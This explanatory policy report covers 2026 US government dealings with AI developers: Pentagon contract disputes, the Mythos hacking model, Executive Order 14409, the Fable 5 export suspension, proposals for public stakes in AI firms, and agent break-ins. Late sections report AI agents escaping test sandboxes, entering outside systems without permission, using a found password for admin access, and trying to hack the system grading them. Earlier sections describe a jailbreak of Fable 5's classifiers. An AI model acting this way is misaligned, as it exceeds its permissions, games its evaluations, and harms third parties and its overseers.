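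The other provision requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts and subcontracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as testing, urgent operations or sharing threat intelligence, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

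The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, which partly answers Anthropic's first worry, but Anthropic's argument was about surveillance that the law doesn't yet forbid. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, points out that the Biden policy the memorandum replaced listed prohibited uses, and that the memorandum does not.

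### Dependence came before any emergency

The Pentagon made its demand in autumn 2025, after Claude had moved from trials onto classified networks and the department had begun to plan around a product whose terms Anthropic set. Nguyen describes the government as a customer of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A capability jump doesn't explain the demand, which came months before the 2026 war with Iran and before Mythos caused alarm.

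Politics also explains part of the dispute. The department had accepted the same two limits for more than a year, and a different secretary might have continued to. Hegseth's January memo, which applied to every supplier, attacked "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. The terms of use probably came to matter because the department depended on Anthropic, and the response was probably so harsh because Hegseth and Trump were angry at being contradicted in public.

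The same dependence weakened the government's threats. Trump's ban let the Pentagon keep using Claude for six more months, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used it to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. The government had been at the purchase stage, and on 27 February 2026 it tried to move to directing the company's decisions. That attempt failed, and the Pentagon also lost its purchasing arrangement with the company. Under the June memorandum, a new supplier will face the same demand before it signs, when the Pentagon can still choose someone else.

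## Washington's response to the Mythos model

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain, other officials began asking the company for help. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company refused to release it to the public. President Trump's administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. Within three months of the announcement, it recruited three more companies for government testing, issued an executive order on the most capable models, and sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to switch off two such models.

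The table counts days from the announcement, but Anthropic already had the model in February. Unless it told officials privately, they learned of it more than a month later.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | 10 | White House chief of staff meets Anthropic's chief executive |
| About 29 April | 22 | White House objects to Anthropic's plan to share Mythos with some 70 more organizations |
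| 5 May | 28 | Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 21 May | 44 | Trump cancels the signing of an executive order |
| 2 June | 56 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | 66 | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | 80 | Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for selected organizations |
| 30 June | 84 | Commerce Department lifts the controls |
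| 1 August | 116 | Deadline for the order's benchmark, threshold and voluntary framework |

### What Mythos could do

Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), a lawyer's account of the episode, reports that when Anthropic's testers asked the model to escape from a sealed test environment, it did so and emailed one of its developers.

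The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles and was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

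Small gains in reliability matter a lot in a long attack. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can't retry completes all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts (0.9³² ≈ 0.034). At 98% per step, it completes them in about half. This is a simplification because real models can retry, but it explains how steady progress can quite suddenly produce a working attack. AISI still concluded only that Mythos could break into systems with weak security.

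The institute also tracks how fast models' hacking ability grows, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump. Either way, Mythos fits both parts of the definition of a capability jump, because it broke the preceding trend and introduced a dangerous ability.

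Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and frequent critic of Anthropic who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, asked on a podcast whether the company was scaring people again. He concluded that this time the danger was "more on the real side".

Anthropic responded to the danger with Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar one. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected other companies to match Mythos within months and Chinese developers to offer the same abilities in downloadable models within 12 to 18 months. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

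### The first month

On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Seven weeks earlier Trump had posted that his administration "will not do business with them again!" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Both sides called the meeting productive. At the end of June Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks on what became the executive order, so that work would have begun within days of the meeting.

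The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was using Mythos by late April, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before the announcement. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the agency used Mythos to test American military defences and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting a way for other agencies to bypass the label.

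Late that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organizations to the original 50, and the White House objected. It feared misuse, and the fear had some basis, because a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve about 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use.

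The objection seems to have put the government's needs first, as a priority order under the Defense Production Act would have, though no legal order is known. On 2 June, about five weeks after the objection, Anthropic added about 150 organizations instead of 70, and said it had done so after working closely with the government and its partners. The objection probably delayed the expansion but didn't make it smaller. Neither side has explained what changed.

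### Testing agreements and a cancelled ceremony

By early May the administration was openly divided between economic and technology advisers, who feared anything that would slow new models, and security officials, who feared a major cyberattack. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes one plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments use. One of its sources said the plan predated Mythos's release.

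On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before and after release. The department had already renegotiated similar 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's policies. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that refusals don't keep testers from finding out the worst a model can do. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

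The agreements carried out the administration's July 2025 promise to work with companies on vetting models for security risks, so their timing alone doesn't show that Mythos caused them. Mythos more likely affected how quickly they came and how much notice they got. The agreements also exposed a dispute over who should do the testing. Soon after the announcement went up, the White House, which was working on an executive order, had CAISI take it down, a person familiar with the matter told Axios for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The Washington Post had reported that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds, and the White House seemed to be leaning towards the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask about reports that CAISI had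 been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

The draft order was ready by 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it. Overnight, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks lobbied against it, and Trump called off the ceremony, saying he didn't want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as something "doomers wanted". Sacks had called the hacking danger real a month before, so he must have objected to the remedy. Musk and Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to object, since both run companies that release AI models.

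Lennett found that the final order shortened the review period, in which companies could give the government access before release, from up to 90 days to 30. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), this cut was enough for Sacks to drop his opposition. Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

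*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability. It also required them to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting White House advisers and CISA.

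In the same 60 days the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets, and the two can then choose together which "trusted partners" will get the model early. To reassure the industry, the order also provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

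Under the text of Trump's order, the 30 days run before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than the public release that several news reports described. Had the order been in force for Mythos Preview, the government's month would have ended on 7 April, when the Glasswing partners got the model, and not in June, when the public got a version. The order therefore offers the government access to a model ahead of the banks and software firms whose products the model would be checking.

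The order covers only hacking. It would not apply to a model that gave expert help with designing a biological virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers, however dangerous that model was.

Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary character a "continuing fiction" that would let officials extend their control. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, said a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

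Koopman is right about the label, though the order attaches no penalty to it. The label would harm a company indirectly, if customers or another agency treated it as an official finding that the model was dangerous.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch its errors. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres as assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money, and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to score just under the threshold and hostile states could learn what worries the NSA. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners.

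Washington's response included no new money. The order is subject to existing appropriations, and its only funding provision required the budget office to look for grant programmes with money available. The White House had reduced CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget. Companies would supply the models and much of the expertise.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

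On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and Glasswing partner, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department's export control bureau directed Anthropic on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

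Commerce relied on its power over exports of sensitive technology, which extends to foreign citizens inside the country, so the directive covered foreign citizens in California as well as users in France. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did for Nvidia's best AI chips in August 2022. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

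The Commerce Department's licence requirement for two AI models fit awkwardly with its existing export rules. Since 2009 the department had told cloud companies that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export, and Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, never the model. The government could reply that the answers matter most, because code for breaking into a computer may itself be controlled technology. No court has settled the point, and one might never do so, because the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. The executive order Trump had signed ten days before the requirement did not prevent it. The order's ban on creating licences for AI models limits only what the section containing it authorizes, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have.

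Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It said the Amazon technique had exposed only routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked out of caution. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

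If that accurately reflects CAISI's view, the government's own testers thought the original safeguards were good, and the directive looks like an overreaction. But the comparison with weaker models proves less than Anthropic suggests, because it covers only what the Amazon researchers happened to ask for. An official who had their report on 12 June couldn't know whether the same trick would work on harder requests that no other model could meet. A few days' pause to check would have been reasonable, but the pause lasted two and a half weeks, and Anthropic says the directive came with no detailed written justification.

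The suspension hurt people the policy was supposed to help. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the ban narrowed the short window companies had been using to repair their systems before attackers caught up.

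Anthropic, which had sued over the supply-chain label within a week of the formal decision, negotiated this time. It trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. On 30 June it lifted all the controls, and both models were available again the next day, with Fable 5 open to users worldwide.

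In return, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work beside government testers, quick warning of new ways around the safeguards, and a large allocation of computing power. The stated object of the directive was nationality, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out. Fable 5's worldwide return suggests that Anthropic had done nothing to exclude them, and that the department had used the only tool it had to get better safeguards and more access.

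### What happened at the August deadline

In late June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, then released it publicly on 9 July after working with officials. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

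The 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group of companies on the framework, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

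The official's statement was about the framework and left open whether the agencies had also finished the tests and set the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified and only developers and researchers will learn it, "as appropriate". So the threshold may well exist, but the public cannot confirm it.

There is no better public evidence that anyone has used it. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that his agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers, but he named none of them and didn't say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. The government had by then excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This makes practical sense because the government can't control who gets such a model after its release, but it leaves out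 the models that officials could never recall if they turned out to be dangerous.

In September the White House still had not published the framework, and companies eager to become trusted partners didn't know how to, The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. There were still no public criteria in October, when Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its own programme, in which security professionals apply to the company for one of three levels of access. Neither the government nor any developer is known to have named a covered frontier model.

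### Cooperation or control

Wiles said in June that government and industry had "worked together in a way we have never seen before", and the claim has some merit. The government took 34 months to go from a warning about fission to a commitment, but only 56 days in this case. Officials did not wait for Congress, which has still not acted. By July they had a rough but usable process, and OpenAI and Google went along with it without a public fight.

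Washington responded quickly partly because of the kind of warning it received. Anthropic announced the danger itself, a British agency confirmed it within days, and officials could picture the harm because hackers were already known to have disabled computers at hospitals and banks. Plans for more testing existed before April, so Mythos doesn't explain the whole response. But it is the best explanation for why the main order was limited to hacking and put a spy agency in charge. An administration that only wanted to test AI would probably not have done either.

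Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, saw the same events as the start of something worse, in which companies would have to "perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut". The trouble with the Fable 5 directive is less a lack of authority than a lack of limits, since the export law gives the department wide powers and few people can challenge how it uses them. "Control without authority" better describes the quieter steps, since neither the objection in April nor the request to OpenAI in June seems to have rested on any statute. OpenAI could have refused the request, but a competitor had just lost its best product overnight.

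The control interpretation is stronger for everything after 12 June. Four weeks after an order that ruled out mandatory approval, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. An anonymous lawyer told Bloomberg Government that such treatment would make developers less willing to volunteer. The worry was sensible, but companies cooperated more that summer, probably because refusing now looked riskier. It is harder to guess whether they would keep cooperating if officials demanded more.

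Of the six forms of involvement, the government had testing access with five developers and, for 18 days, directed one company's decisions about who could use its models. It did not intervene in what the companies train. The order's 30-day period begins only when a developer is preparing to share a model with outsiders, so a company can use a stronger one internally indefinitely without notifying the NSA. Anthropic had Mythos for more than a month before announcing it.

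## Proposals for public ownership of shares in AI companies

The government owned no shares in Anthropic when the Commerce Department's directive led the company to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026. That month President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed that the public own part of the leading AI developers. OpenAI had been suggesting something similar to the administration for more than a year. By December none of these proposals had led to an agreement, but the government already owned a tenth of a large chipmaker.

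### The Intel deal

In August 2025 Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government was taking about 10% of the company. He said he had suggested the figure to Tan, who agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

According to Intel's announcement, the government bought 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. It paid with money it had already promised to give away. About $5.7 billion came from grants for chip factories that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

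The government's Intel shares give it very little power. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its only real source of influence is a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it, so it now has less control over that money than it did as a donor. Other shareholders lost some influence too, since anyone who opposes Intel's board now starts with almost a tenth of the votes against them.

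The deal did very well as an investment. Intel's rising share price lifted the value of the stake to as much as $61 billion, though it had fallen to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Trump said in May that he "should have asked for more" (Malay Mail, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted government stakes in roughly 20 companies in early June and 41 by the end of November, many of them in minerals, chips and quantum computing. Congress has not approved these stakes as a programme, and the legal authority for many of the deals is untested.

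### Four proposals in six months

| Proposal in 2026 | Size | Votes | Use of the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April | Left open | Left open | Payments to citizens from a diversified fund |
| Sanders's bill, June | 50% of the stock of large AI companies | Full voting shares, held by a commission | Yearly payments to everyone, later health care, education and housing |
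| OpenAI's reported offer, July | 5%, with other developers giving similar amounts | No board seats | A public fund loosely like Alaska's |
| Trump's remark to TIME, September | None given | None given | None given |

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a fund that would hold shares in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and would pay the returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. Policymakers and companies would work out together where the first money would come from. OpenAI called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes the passage on the fund in full.

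Sanders announced his plan on 2 June and introduced the bill on 18 June. Companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and they would use the fund's shareholder votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest, so that the public's half would be in the AI business. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control in November, but a president who opposes the bill could still veto it.

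On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. OpenAI would donate the shares to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations as very preliminary. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly to the idea in June.

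OpenAI's plan assumed that Anthropic would join, but a source told Reuters the same day that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic declined to comment, Freifeld and Alper reported. A month earlier, Trump had said of the AI companies, "I have spoken to all of them" (Fortune, 2026). Both statements could be true if he had raised the general idea of sharing AI's gains but not a specific deal. Anthropic's policy paper had mentioned sovereign wealth funds as one option, and Dario Amodei has suggested paying everyone a basic income out of taxes on AI firms, which would distribute the money without giving the state any shares.

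Trump commented most recently in an interview with TIME on 28 September, when he said he would not nationalize the AI laboratories. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also warned that regulation can put companies out of business (TIME, 2026, interview transcript). He seems to see a stake as a good investment, not a way to control AI.

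No frontier AI developer is publicly known to have agreed to a stake since then. The administration has turned its attention to Nvidia. In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to invest, but he worried that a purchase could expose the government to charges of insider trading. Officials had not raised the idea with the company, and The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that Nvidia has no unpaid grants to convert into shares.

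OpenAI and Anthropic have no such grants either, so the government would have to buy the shares, take them through a tax or accept them as a gift. Buying them would be expensive, and a tax would require an act of Congress. A gift became harder for Anthropic once it listed on the stock market in November, because its directors would have to justify to public shareholders a gift worth close to $100 billion.

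### What 5% and 50% would buy

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. The comparison below shows what each of the two stakes would be worth per person at that valuation, if divided equally among about 340 million Americans.

| | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Value per American | about $125 | about $1,250 |
| Yearly payment per American, at 5% of the value | about $6 | about $63 |
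| Votes, if all shares count equally | 1 in 20 | Half, enough to block any motion but not to pass one alone |
| Votes on Intel's terms | None of its own on most matters | None of its own on most matters |

Sanders's estimate of more than $1,000 a year per person covers many companies. It assumes that they are worth $14 trillion together, so his fund would hold $7 trillion in shares, and 5% of that is $350 billion a year. But OpenAI was projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026, so it has no profits to pay out. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he doesn't expect normal dividends from AI firms "for a very long time". Until then, the fund would have to sell shares in the loss-making companies to get money from them. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the fund's voting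 power would shrink with it.

The bill's wording also affects how many votes the government would get. The Trusted Professional, a magazine for New York accountants, describes the tax as a transfer of equity equal to 50% of a company's outstanding ownership interests. If a company met it by issuing one new share for every two existing shares, the government would own a third of the shares, worth $284 billion in OpenAI's case. To give the government half, the company would have to double its number of shares.

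Even half the ordinary votes may not be enough to control a developer. Since OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, its nonprofit foundation has appointed the directors of the business. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of the company but holds special shares that give him a majority of the votes. A 5% stake in either company would let the government attend the annual meeting but give it little power over decisions. A law meant to give the public control would have to override these arrangements as well as transfer the stock.

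### The case for a public stake

Sanders argues that AI companies owe the public a share because they trained their models on the collective work of humanity. A better argument for people who want to spread the gains but don't accept that debt is that a public fund owning part of these companies would act as insurance. If AI takes over a lot of paid work, income will move from workers to the companies' owners, and the fund will gain value as workers lose income. If AI disappoints, the fund will be worth little, but fewer people will need it.

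A tax on profits would do some of this more simply, but the government's existing 21% tax on corporate profits raises nothing from a company that loses money while its value climbs. Shares would let it benefit from expected profits now. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Steven Hill and John Menke accept this argument but call 5% far too little. They calculate that 5% of six leading companies would be worth about $800 billion. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if prices grew by 10% a year, or roughly $400 a year for each American, and then the money would be gone. They would prefer a permanent fund that spends only its returns.

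Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. Shares are probably not the right tool for this. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't normally vote on training runs or release dates. In June the Commerce Department used a directive to decide who could use Anthropic's best models, which a 5% shareholder could not have done.

### An owner that also regulates

The main objection to a stake is the conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven, a Cato policy analyst, told CBS News that the referee would have "a personal stake in the teams". At Anthropic's November value of almost $2 trillion, a public fund holding 5% of the company would lose about $10 billion if a directive like the June suspension cut the share price by a tenth. The prospect of that loss would give officials with a real safety concern a reason to delay acting. If the government owned part of OpenAI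 and none of Anthropic, it would have a reason to suspend Anthropic's models, because doing so would raise the value of its own holding.

Equal stakes in every large developer, as OpenAI proposed, would remove the government's financial reason to favour one over the others. They would not protect a start-up in which the government owned nothing, and would leave officials with an interest in the growth of the whole industry. The government already has some interest in that growth through taxes and the economy, so a 5% stake would add to an existing conflict of interest. A 50% stake would make that conflict much larger, especially if voters came to rely on a yearly payment.

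That reliance also explains the worry about bailouts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". The phrase fits a purchase of new shares, which would put public money into the company, but not a donation or Sanders's tax. Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The fund would still shrink, and a politician who had promised everyone $1,000 a year would be under pressure to rescue the companies that funded it.

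David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised Sanders's plan, warning of a "corporate-government fusion" and a system of social control like China's. The R Street Institute argues in more detail that officials who part-own AI companies would influence which research gets support and which answers a model may give, and that companies would compete for political favour. It points to U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. People who wanted to save those jobs would consider that a success, but a government that can keep a steel plant open for political reasons could also press a developer to drop a line of safety research or soften a model's answers about the president.

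Sanders's critics also say that half-ownership would drive AI companies abroad, The Center Square reports. A truly one-time tax would not give companies a reason to leave after they had paid it, but investors who had lost half their holding would probably expect another, and new companies would have a strong reason to start elsewhere. The owners would also argue in court that the tax was a seizure, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

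Non-voting shares, or terms like Intel's, would remove most of the worry about political steering. They would also give up the public voice that Sanders wants, and they would not reduce the financial conflict, since non-voting shares lose just as much value when a regulator acts against the company.

An independent fund could keep officials away from the shares. Supporters often cite Norway's fund of more than $2 trillion, which pays for about a fifth of the country's annual budget, according to ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian state doesn't regulate the companies in the fund. An American fund holding American AI shares would lack that protection, and under Sanders's proposal the president would nominate the fund's commissioners. OpenAI's April design is better on this point than its July offer, because a fund invested across the whole economy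 would have much less to lose from a strict decision about one developer.

### What prompted the proposals

The stated reasons for the proposals were to share wealth and respond to job losses. Trump said in June that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from it. He had reason to care, because unease about AI was growing among his own voters and technology companies had laid off more than 142,000 people that year, several of which cited AI. OpenAI could hope that giving away 5% would improve its relations with Washington and help it avoid having to give up something closer to the 50% Sanders proposed.

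The idea of public ownership of shares in AI companies predates the capability jump of 2026. Sam Altman first suggested it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. That was a year before the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss steepened. The Intel deal also predates the jump, and its profits seem to have impressed Trump more than any model did. He boasted about them less than three weeks before he proposed a partnership with AI companies, and he mentioned them again to TIME in September.

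AI progress helped make 2026 the year politicians took up the idea. R Street traces the latest talk of nationalization partly to Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April, and OpenAI justified its April paper by saying that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was approaching. Better models also brought in enough money to make a stake worth having. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew 47-fold between early 2025 and May 2026. But neither Trump nor Sanders cited a test result or a dangerous ability, as officials did when they limited Executive Order 14409 to hacking. Without the jump in capabilities, Altman would still have made his pitch and Trump would still have had his Intel profits. Sanders would probably have introduced his bill too, though perhaps later and with less attention.

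## The agent break-ins of 2026, the White House accord and the bills in Congress

In July 2026, a month after Trump and Sanders proposed public stakes in AI companies, the companies began to disclose that their AI agents had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. Mythos had alarmed officials because of what a hacker might do with it, but nobody had told these agents to attack the systems they entered. Washington's response over the following months therefore shows how it handles accidents rather than new abilities.

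### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's case came first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets in July that nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the system grading their work. One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into outsiders' systems, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. One of the Claude models found a password, used it to gain administrator access and changed system settings. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them online. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies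 in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

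Careless test set-ups can explain how an agent reached the internet, but not why it kept going once it was there. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Freedom Bunker reports that in late July Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

### The calls to slow down

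On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. They said they turned to the government because of an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

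On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could build a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thought this would partly need government support. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

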